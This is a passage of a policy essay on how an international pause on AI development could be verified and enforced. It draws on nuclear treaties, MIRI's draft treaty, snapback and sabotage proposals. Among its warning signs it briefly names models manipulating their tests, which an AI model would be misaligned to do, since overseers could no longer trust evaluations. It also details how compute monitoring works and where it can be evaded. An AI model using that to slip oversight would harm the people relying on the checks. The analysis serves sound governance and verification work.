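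How an AI pause sets its limit would affect how companies behave before it begins. If governments froze every developer at its current level, each would gain by training the strongest model it could before the pause, as the nuclear powers hurried to finish their tests before the talks of October 1958. A limit based on how close models are to being dangerous would reduce that incentive, because a developer that had exceeded it would have to delete the models it had hurried to train.

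## What verification of an AI pause would have to show, and how soon

Wherever negotiators set the limit, each side would want evidence that the other was keeping to it. Each nuclear case left outsiders unable to see something important, and together the cases suggest four demands on an inspection system for AI:

- Each party declares what it has at the start, and others can check the declaration. North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium in 1992 and never let inspectors find out how much more it had made.
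- Inspectors see preparation as well as the forbidden act. The Soviet Union spent many months readying its test sites before September 1961, but the public had two days' notice of the first explosion.
- Inspection covers other routes to the same capability. North Korea bought centrifuges while inspectors watched its frozen reactor.
- The record has no gaps. Iran withheld recordings and removed cameras in 2021 and 2022, and inspectors still don't know how many centrifuge parts it made in the meantime.

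The fullest published attempts to meet such demands come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed dozens of ways to check on AI development and estimated how long each would take to build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, built many of them into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The institute wants a halt, which gives its researchers a reason to believe that one can be verified, but they are frank about the weak points. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a similar system but take most of its mechanisms from the 2024 survey, so their support adds little independent evidence.

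### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during the run. It measures computing capacity in multiples of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Limit | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | No training run may exceed this | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many |
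| 10²³ operations | No further training of an existing model may exceed this | In mid-2025, 50 to 100 existing models had taken more than 10²⁴ to train |
| 10²² operations | Larger runs need approval in advance | About a week's work for 16 H100s |
| 16 H100s or the equivalent | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored sites | About $500,000 worth of chips in 2025 |

A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

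These limits are below what developers had already reached in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose them partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and partly to leave room for better methods. They call the numbers best guesses. The September proposal would set its limit by how far a model is from being dangerous. There is no agreed way to measure that, whereas inspectors can at least count operations.

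### Finding the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to find every cluster above the size limit, bring it into a declared site, and submit a register with the location, type and number of its chips. It would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would compare the register with chip makers' sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and visit the sites to count the chips.

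Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. An appendix to the draft therefore has authorities start monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and allows two years to find the rest. This two-year timetable contradicts the 120-day deadline in the treaty text, but it is more believable. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors could still account for most computing capacity within days.

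Chips that are already hidden are a harder problem. The draft estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include these chips, which American export rules were meant to keep out, and their owners would probably want a promise that they would not be punished for declaring them. Scher and Thiergart think a government could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it had them, so they advise inspectors to track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on spotting suspicious buildings. This should work well for new chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

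Tracking chips from the factory would also show preparation. Satellite images can reveal new data centres and power lines, but they rarely show whether a data centre is for AI. The draft lets chip production continue under supervision, and the treaty's governing council may cap annual output so that no country can accumulate the means for a rapid breakout. Without a cap, the parties could keep adding chips throughout the halt, just as Iran finished its conversion plant during its suspension, and each would need less and less time to break out. Scher and colleagues also considered having countries give up their chips and chip factories, which might extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI models.

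### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a model and running a finished one both consist of basic arithmetic, so a count of chips doesn't show whether anyone is breaking the rules. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre shows what its chips were doing for most of the time. If the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden training run, the operator has kept to the limit.

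The draft's low limit makes this demanding. According to its figures, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 1.2 days. To rule out a forbidden run over 100 days, inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 per cent of the chips' time. At a data centre with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.9 per cent. At Isfahan in 2005, inspectors accounted for all but 1 per cent of the uranium. A limit ten times higher would be much easier to check, since almost 12 per cent of the chips' time at the smaller data centre could go unexplained, but it would also permit more capable models.

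Occasional visits would not be enough either. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit in under three hours. The draft requires continuous monitoring at every declared site, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check.

Inspectors can check the developer's account by auditing its training records. The developer keeps a full transcript of each run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors then repeat small parts of the run in another data centre and see whether the results match the transcript. In principle, they need to report only whether the transcript is accurate. But the developer would have to bring its most valuable secrets into that data centre, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with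 the equipment there.

Another method restricts how chips communicate. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but a much smaller group can answer users' questions on its own. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128 and only slowly with the rest. They could confirm the arrangement with cameras and physical checks, without reading code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. The method could stop working if developers found ways to train with less communication, and it might interfere with permitted services that handle images or video.

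Inspectors could also measure a data centre's electricity and network use while it does work they have approved, then watch for changes. They would need to read the code at first, and again whenever the work changed substantially. A more ambitious option is to seal a secure processor in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip, to record or restrict what the chip does. Manufacturers could later build the same functions into new chips.

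### How long the tools would take

The times below are the survey's estimates of how long each mechanism would take to develop.

| Mechanism | What it would show | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, checked by counting | Where the declared chips are | Under a year | Misses undeclared chips |
| Satellite images | New data centres, chip factories and power lines | Under a year | Rarely show whether a site is for AI |
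| Interviews and whistleblower protection | Hidden projects, false declarations, forbidden research | Under a year | Depend on people being willing to talk |
| Limits on communication between groups of chips | That a group is not part of a large training run | Under a year | New training methods could defeat them |
| Joint monitoring of gates and perimeters | Chips entering or leaving a data centre | Under two years | Does not show how the chips are used |
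| Electricity and network readings | Whether the chips' work has changed | Under two years | Inspectors must sometimes read the code |
| Secure processor added beside existing chips | What the chip is doing | One to three years | Either side might suspect a hidden flaw |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's records are true | One to five years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
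| Chips that report their location | Where each chip is | Two to four years | Existing chips may not be secure enough |
| New chips with secure monitoring built in | What the chip is doing | Two to five years | Would have to replace most existing chips |

The estimates date from November 2024, and the longest ones do not seem to have come down since. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring built into chips and still expected it to take two to five years. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, judged that none of the main verification technologies was mature. Barely 50 people worked on them worldwide, by a measure it called optimistic. So if governments wanted a verified pause in 2027, they would have to rely mainly on the top half of the table.

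### Research as a second route

Even if large training runs halt, developers can still make AI more capable by finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have been worth about two years of ordinary progress.

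The draft therefore also restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training outside monitored sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. A research office would decide which projects are forbidden and which may continue under supervision. Researchers could still work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

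Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit on computing power whenever tests show that a model has reached a given performance with less. But if research continued freely, the limit would have to fall by about two-thirds each year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

To verify a ban on research, inspectors would have to monitor people. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation, and whistleblowers and their families could get asylum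 abroad. Such measures need no new technology and can uncover things that nobody had thought to measure. In 2002, for example, an exile group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites. Still, the draft concedes that a small team with ordinary computers might escape notice, especially if it worked on a different kind of AI that needs few chips.

AI has also begun to do some of this research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the field much just by running. That is no longer safe to assume, because the Institute for Progress finds that each recent release has taken over more research tasks from people. A pause that stopped training but let companies use their existing models for research would repeat the mistake of the 1994 freeze, which left enrichment uninspected.

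Monitoring how models are used is harder than monitoring training. Inspectors would have to know where every copy of a model is running and then check what it is doing. According to Scher and Thiergart, the best hope is to keep each model's weights in a few heavily guarded data centres, but it could take many years to protect them against the most capable governments. It is too late to do this for models that anyone can download.

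### Spies and surprise inspections

The draft allows for inspectors missing some things. The United States and China would each do their own verification, using satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. As in older arms treaties, every party would promise not to interfere with these methods or hide things from them.

If a party had credible information about a secret site, it could ask for a surprise inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council could order one only by consensus, and the United States and China would be its first two members. Each could block an inspection of its own territory, although the system exists largely to reassure these two governments about each other. A veto would arouse suspicion, but it would be weak evidence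 of cheating, as Iraq's obstruction showed. The draft would be stronger if a country had no vote on inspections of its own sites.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detection cannot stop a country from breaking the treaty openly. They also say it is hard to predict how well the draft would prevent secret government projects or projects in countries that never joined.

### The objection that AI cannot be counted

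Sceptics argue that arms control is a poor model for an AI pause because a warhead is a distinct object with one purpose, while AI is a general capability used throughout ordinary business.

The usual reply is that inspectors can count the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. China is developing its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues think it would still be hard for outsiders to build a new one in secret. Earlier treaties also relied on substitutes that were easier to count. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers.

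This is a good answer for large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips. It is much weaker for research and for existing models, because neither necessarily requires a large cluster. Governments could probably verify a halt to large training runs long before they could verify that AI had stopped improving. People who disagree about whether a pause can be verified often have different kinds of pause in mind.

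### The objection that inspection exposes secrets

Inspection that reveals too much can prevent an agreement, which is why Coe and Vaynman suggested a neutral monitor. Under the draft, by contrast, the technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, and inspectors from both countries would be involved in every run that needed approval.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their rules offer some protection. Inspectors could not remove data from a site, and the runs they reviewed would be small and use only approved methods, so a rival might learn little about the frontier from these runs. It could learn more from military data centres and from the large ones that keep serving customers. The draft would allow sensitive sites to use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors,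 but Scher and colleagues worry that other parties would see this as unfair.

In the longer term, technology could let inspectors report whether a company has complied without revealing its secrets. When inspectors repeat part of a training run, for example, they can report only yes or no. The Institute for Progress describes an AI inspector that would read confidential material, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped, though both sides would first have to trust the AI.

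Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. That makes an early pause possible in principle, but it means that inspections would be most intrusive at the start, when the parties trust each other least. The limits on communication between chips are the main exception. Like the sensor at the missile factory gate in the 1980s, they let inspectors check one narrow point without seeing much else.

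AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that on-site inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. The Institute for Progress warns that a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. These claims are compatible, since inspectors with enough access could probably catch a large run, but it is far from clear that Washington or Beijing would grant that access.

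### What could be ready before talks begin

An interim halt would start long before a full inspection system existed. In 1994, inspectors confirmed the freeze at Yongbyon about five weeks after the agreement. The interim deal with Iran took effect about two months after the parties agreed to it. Both times the IAEA already had trained inspectors who knew the main plants. No comparable body exists for AI, so negotiators would have to begin with whatever governments and companies had prepared on their own.

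Much of that preparation needs no treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, and that companies install cameras and other monitoring equipment in advance. The United States and China could notify each other before their largest training runs and exchange confidential lists of data centres every year. With those lists, an interim halt could begin at the largest sites, where inspectors would count the chips and restrict communication between them or confirm that the operator had switched them off. This approach would leave small clusters and most research unchecked, so it would suit a halt of a few months better than one of several years.

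Companies could also start keeping full training records now, for inspectors to check once both sides had a data centre they trusted. If only the companies held the records in the meantime, they could withhold them, as Iran did with its camera recordings. An AI company could avoid that problem by leaving an encrypted copy with an outside body, which could later confirm that nobody had changed the records.

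Work on the slower verification tools would have to start before a pause began. In Gan's main example, the agreement stopped being worthwhile after about 19 months, and by the survey's estimate, new chips with built-in secure monitoring would take longer than that. Adding a secure processor beside existing chips might take one to three years, so it might not be ready in time if work started on the first day of the pause.

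The Institute for Progress recommends that the American government and AI companies form a consortium to develop verification tools. The consortium would build test clusters, which could cost tens of millions of dollars each, and eventually a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could check. It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their computers. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would provide evidence of how the tools perform against people trying to defeat them, which the published estimates lack.

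A pause among American companies alone could begin sooner. The institute thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules without new technology. The outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire could also gain useful experience. But a domestic pause would not meet Amodei's condition that a freeze include China.

The institute cites Vela, the American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, as a model for government-funded work on verification. But the Soviet Union distrusted such research, and American officials later charged some of their own test preparations to the programme. China might similarly distrust verification tools that the American government had developed with American AI companies. The institute recommends preparing verification measures jointly with China through the new dialogue, but in the same report it calls for tighter controls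 on chips and more American spying on Chinese AI development, which would make that cooperation harder to arrange.

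## Tripwires and responses agreed beforehand

Inspections help only if somebody acts on what the inspectors find. When North Korea ended its freeze in 2002, governments knew within days but had no response ready. A tripwire is meant to prevent that by settling the response in advance. It has four parts:

- an event that the other parties can observe;
- a person or body that decides whether the event has happened;
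- a response;
- a deadline for the response to begin.

A threshold with no agreed response does little to deter a government from crossing it, because it adds only embarrassment to what the government would lose. Scientists meeting in Beijing, for example, called for a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators or help build weapons of mass destruction. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests adding early-warning thresholds, which a model would reach before it crossed one of these lines, and making developers show their own governments that their systems will not cross them. These proposals define what counts as a crossing and let each government judge its own developers. But the Chinese government still wouldn't know what the US government would do if an American model crossed a line, or vice versa.

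In 1993 President Clinton warned that he would prepare American nuclear tests if another country tested, which came closer to a full tripwire. Preparing was a small step and easy to reverse, so he could order it at once when China tested, while leaving open whether to go further.

### How snapback removed the veto

The most carefully designed tripwire in the nuclear cases is the snapback in UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the JCPOA in July 2015 and ended the earlier UN sanctions on Iran. The Council can normally impose sanctions only if nine of its fifteen members vote for them and none of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) vetoes them. Russia or China could therefore have blocked any new UN sanctions on Iran.

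The resolution got round this by reversing the question. The Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, and they would return if it did not agree. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, which follows the Council's practice, sets out the relevant paragraphs. The timetable is short:

1. A state taking part in the JCPOA notifies the Council of something it believes to be "significant non-performance" of the deal.
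2. If no member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president proposes one.
3. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution within 30 days of the notification, all the earlier sanctions apply again.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council that was still in the Iran nuclear deal could restore the sanctions alone by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains.

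The JCPOA also had its own dispute procedure, which was supposed to come first. A joint commission had 15 days to settle a complaint, foreign ministers could take another 15, and a three-member board could give a non-binding opinion. The two procedures together would take about 65 days, well within the deal's one-year breakout time.

Snapback had a clear response and a firm deadline, but the event that triggered it was vague. The resolution did not define significant non-performance or require inspectors or a court to find it. One participant's belief that it had occurred was enough to start the countdown. The Council therefore did not need to determine anything, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reports that it restored the sanctions after determining that Iran had failed to perform.

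Who counted as a participant therefore mattered a great deal. On 14 August 2020, only two of the Security Council's fifteen members supported an American attempt to extend an arms embargo on Iran, and six days later the United States triggered snapback (Just Security, 2020). The United States had left the JCPOA two years earlier, but in a paper it sent to the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and gave it "a fixed right" to start the process, regardless of its actions on the deal. Most of the Council disagreed and took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but few other governments applied them. The automatic procedure still depended on other states accepting that the right party had started it.

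### The sanctions return

Britain, France and Germany had never left the JCPOA, so their right to use snapback was much stronger, but it would expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. On 12 August 2025 they wrote to the Council that the conditions for snapback had been met, and on 28 August they gave formal notice, according to a report by the United Nations (2025). They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not meet these terms in time. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the resolution failed without a veto, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

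The procedure worked as its designers intended, but governments disputed whether the Europeans had started it correctly. According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), a complaint first had to go through the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had opened that procedure in January 2020. They had then left it unresolved for more than five years, which made this objection possible.

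The sanctions did not bring the inspectors back. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on 9 September on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran ended that arrangement in November after the agency's board censured it again. At the end of the year, the UN told the Council that there was no agreement on the way forward. A year later, inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites. The loss of access began with the attacks of June 2025 and was not caused by snapback, but snapback gave Iran another grievance and removed a threat that the Europeans could have bargained with.

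### Did the threat restrain Iran?

The threat of snapback did not stop Iran's advances between 2019 and 2025. Iran passed one JCPOA limit after another until it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The Europeans could have restored the sanctions at any point but waited until Israel and the United States had bombed the enrichment plants.

The threat of snapback may have prevented something worse. Iran took its first steps past the limits in small, announced stages, stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and did not build up a stock of uranium enriched above 60 per cent. Fear of snapback would explain this restraint, but so would fear of an air strike or a wish to keep a deal possible, and the evidence is not enough to tell these motives apart.

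The Europeans had good reasons to wait. Snapback restored all the earlier UN sanctions together, and the Europeans could use it only once. It would have ended the deal they were trying to save, and in January 2020 Iran's foreign minister threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they took the matter to the Security Council. American sanctions had already cut Iran's oil exports, so the UN sanctions would have added less pressure than the deal's designers had expected.

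Suppose, using invented numbers, that each small step by a rival does the other parties 2 units of harm, while imposing the full penalty does them 10, because they lose the inspections and everything else the agreement gives them. No single step is then worth answering with the full penalty. After eight steps they have suffered 16 units of harm and would have done better to respond at the start, but each time they could hope that the latest step would be the last. A rival that understands this will keep its steps small. If the parties instead had a penalty that did them only 1 unit of harm and reversed a single step, they would gain by using it every time.

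Snapback also became too slow. By April 2022 Iran's breakout time was down to a few weeks or less, so it could have made enough material for a first bomb before the Council's 30-day period ended. A month-long response process for an AI pause would have the same defect if the time available to respond had shrunk to less than a month.

### Warning signs and brakes

Several writers have proposed tripwires for AI. Shlomit Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries should negotiate when to brake rather than how fast to move. They would agree on warning signs, and specified development work would slow or pause once those signs showed a dangerous capability approaching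 faster than safeguards could keep up. The signs could include:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without people;
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities;
- unusual increases in computing;
- development practices that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, had already suggested that panels of independent experts from government and industry could assess whether companies and states comply. Those that did would gain trust and market access, and the others would face increasingly severe consequences. She wants a coalition such as the G20 to back this, because an understanding between the United States and China would not be enough.

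The main weakness is that the triggering event is hard to define. Negotiators would have to set a threshold for each warning sign, and two governments could read the same increase in computing as aggressive scaling or as ordinary commercial growth. The deadline is also hard to apply, because development has to slow before the dangerous capability arrives and nobody knows when that will be.

The FATF is a useful model for graded penalties. It puts countries with weak controls under increased monitoring and reserves its harshest measures for a short blacklist. Banks elsewhere then become warier of dealing with countries on either list. Wagman, who helped to run the system, writes that it has changed behaviour on a large scale. North Korea and Iran are both on the blacklist and kept advancing their nuclear programmes, although the list was never meant to stop those programmes. The United States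 and China would also be much harder to isolate than most countries the FATF has disciplined.

Brookings recommends discussing red lines only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Wagman thinks that rivals can agree without trust if cheating is likely enough to be detected and the consequences are severe enough. The JCPOA supports her view, because Iran and the United States accepted the snapback of UN sanctions while deeply distrusting each other.

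### Trade penalties

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to restrict trade to bring China into a mutual one. The tripwire is a Chinese refusal, as judged by the United States, and the response is less trade. Their summary of the idea sets no deadline. A threat of this kind particularly needs one, because China can refuse simply by continuing to talk, and without a date Washington would never have to decide that the talks had failed.

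Recent events make the threat less believable. During 2025 the two countries rapidly increased trade and technology restrictions against each other, then negotiated to remove them. By the end of that year Washington was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce, according to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). If Washington would not risk the truce over spying that had already happened, Beijing might doubt that it would do so over an AI agreement. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), American policy on technology controls is pulled between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and a middle path is more likely than either. A middle path would leave the threat's credibility uncertain.

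The threat could also drive China away. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. She wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest. A trade penalty would link the two and seem to confirm the warning. But talks without any pressure give China no new reason to accept limits. Goldstein and Salib's premise suggests pairing the threat with an offer, since a deal that let China keep up would need less coercion than one that kept it behind.

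### Triggers in earlier arms agreements

*Trust but Quantify*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, scores and ranks the verification systems of 31 arms agreements on six features. One is whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. The others are the number of inspection mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, the provisions for satellites and other national means of monitoring, and the phases of a weapon's life that the agreement covers. Users can change how much each feature counts, so the ranking depends partly on judgement.

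In a companion project, Schwab looks only at trigger mechanisms. The project covers nuclear, chemical and biological agreements since 1963 that at least one of the United States, Russia and China has signed. Its aim is to determine whether the nuclear ones follow a distinct template that could transfer to AI.

These comparisons could help negotiators word the trigger of a tripwire. Automatic inspections avoid an argument about whether suspicion is strong enough to justify a visit. Under the draft AI treaty, a council that decides by consensus would have to settle that question before a surprise inspection. But none of the six features covers what happens after inspectors find a violation. The studies also compare only agreements that states were willing to sign, and states may sign more readily when the response to a violation is weak. Schwab describes AI development as centred on states,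 but American companies currently make most of the decisions that a trigger would have to govern.

### Sabotage as the response

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher response. They argued that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. States would threaten to sabotage any project that came close, starting with covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

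The proposal's clearest example of a triggering event is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. The proposal includes a response, but each government would decide for itself, mostly from its own intelligence, whether a rival had begun. It would then have to respond before the project succeeded, however soon that might be.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the idea against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line: a rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and they must be able to explain it. The other four are the means to respond, the will to respond, a penalty larger than the gain, and a rival who weighs consequences. It considers the red line the weakest part, because fully automated research might lead to superintelligence too quickly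 for anyone to respond, and because AI's share of research grows smoothly, with no clear point at which the line is crossed. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* argues that this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to make the threat.

It also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If sabotage only causes delay, a state has to threaten attacks on other things its rival values, and those attacks are more likely to start a war.

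Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that line lies. Continued talks could clarify such lines, and early, limited sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that the danger of mistaken attacks comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposal.

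That last point is a fair reply to people who prefer an unrestrained race. It is a weaker reply to people who prefer an agreed pause, because a pause with inspectors would give governments better evidence and a body to hear the dispute before anyone attacked.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence works. The figures are personal judgements, but Delaney is fairly sympathetic to this kind of deterrence and still thinks it will probably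 not work.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage of AI with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Iran is also the best evidence of the drawbacks of such a response, because inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025. Bombing a data centre might create a similar problem, because copies of the model could survive elsewhere.

The table compares snapback with the three proposals.

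| Tripwire | Event | Who decides | Response | Deadline | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN snapback | "Significant non-performance" | Any state in the deal | All earlier UN sanctions return | 30 days | A small response |
| Wagman | Shared warning signs | Expert panels | Development slows or pauses; escalating costs | Before the dangerous capability arrives | Levels for the signs |
| Salib | China refuses a mutual deal | The United States | Less trade | None in the summary | A date |
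| Threatened sabotage | A bid for superintelligence, such as fully automated research | Each rival | Sabotage, then attacks | Before the project succeeds | A shared judge |

### False alarms and escalation

Even a good monitoring system will raise mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2 per cent chance of cheating in any month, and that the system raises an alarm in 90 per cent of months with cheating and 5 per cent of months without it. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is cheating is only about 27 per cent. A rival that never cheated would have a 46 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year.

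An automatic penalty would then usually punish an innocent party. If a second, equally accurate and fully independent check also raised an alarm, the chance of real cheating would rise to about 87 per cent. This is the argument for joint fact-finding, in which both sides examine the evidence before any serious response, as the JCPOA's joint commission was supposed to do. Fact-finding uses up part of the response window, so it needs its own deadline, which the parties should not be able to keep extending as they could with the Europeans' complaint of 2020.

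Joint fact-finding is also harder if the evidence comes from spies. A government may be unwilling to show a rival how it got the evidence, and the rival can then deny the accusation. On-site inspectors avoid much of this problem because both sides already know what the inspectors can see.

Advances made in small steps need a different remedy. In Delaney's example, the United States slowly adds computing capacity and lengthens its training runs, so China never sees a clear moment to act. MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would mean giving up some benefits of advanced AI, and developers could still build up to just below the line. A graded response makes this less attractive because each further step brings some penalty, even if none justifies the largest one.

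Graded sabotage is riskier than graded sanctions, because the target may respond to sabotage meant as a warning by advancing its program, as Iran did after the explosion at Natanz in 2021. MIRI's essay reports that in war games on AI, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly while both kept developing AI. Its author had never seen sabotage halt a project in such a game, even when it was unrestricted, though he admits that the sample is small.

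States could also try to protect their projects. If frontier developers became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile or air strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney suggests that people who favour this kind of deterrence should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. This advice conflicts with protecting models from theft, so governments that followed it would be accepting a serious risk to keep the threat of sabotage believable.

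A response can also destroy the agreement it was supposed to protect, as the suspension of fuel oil to North Korea did in 2002. A country that answered a small violation of an AI pause by restarting its largest training runs would end the pause, even if its threat to do so had been credible. The interim deal with Iran allowed a better response, because the six powers could have withheld one instalment of Iran's money until it complied, without ending the inspections. Parties to an AI pause could similarly delay approval for a violator's smaller training runs, or hold back a shipment of chips, while they examined the evidence together.

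## End dates, review dates and the right to leave

Penalties discourage parties from breaking a limit. A party also has less reason to break a limit if it has a legal way out, and treaties provide this in four main ways.

| Device | What it does | How it discourages an early advance | How it can encourage one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry, or sunset clause | Ends a limit on a set date unless the parties renew it | A party that wants the capability can wait for it | Every party knows when to be ready and prepares for the day after |
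| Scheduled review | Brings the parties together on a set date to reconsider a limit that stays in force | A party that dislikes the limit can argue for changing it | A party that builds up beforehand can bargain for more |
| Relaxation condition | Loosens a limit once a stated condition is met | Developers put effort into meeting the condition | A party may break the limit if it thinks its rivals will never accept that it has met the condition |
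| Withdrawal after notice | Lets one party leave after a warning | A party can leave openly instead of cheating | The leaver can prepare during the notice period, and the others start preparing as soon as they hear |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined an initial term of 25 years, a review every five years and a right to leave. When the term ended in 1995, the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so a fixed term can lead to a permanent limit.

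### The Iran deal's staggered dates

The JCPOA had separate end dates for its various limits and penalties. The main ones were:

- October 2020 for the UN embargo on arms sales to Iran;
- October 2023 for UN restrictions on its missile programme;
- October 2025 for the right to restore UN sanctions through snapback;
- January 2026 for the cap on the number of centrifuges;
- January 2031 for the caps on enrichment level and uranium stock.

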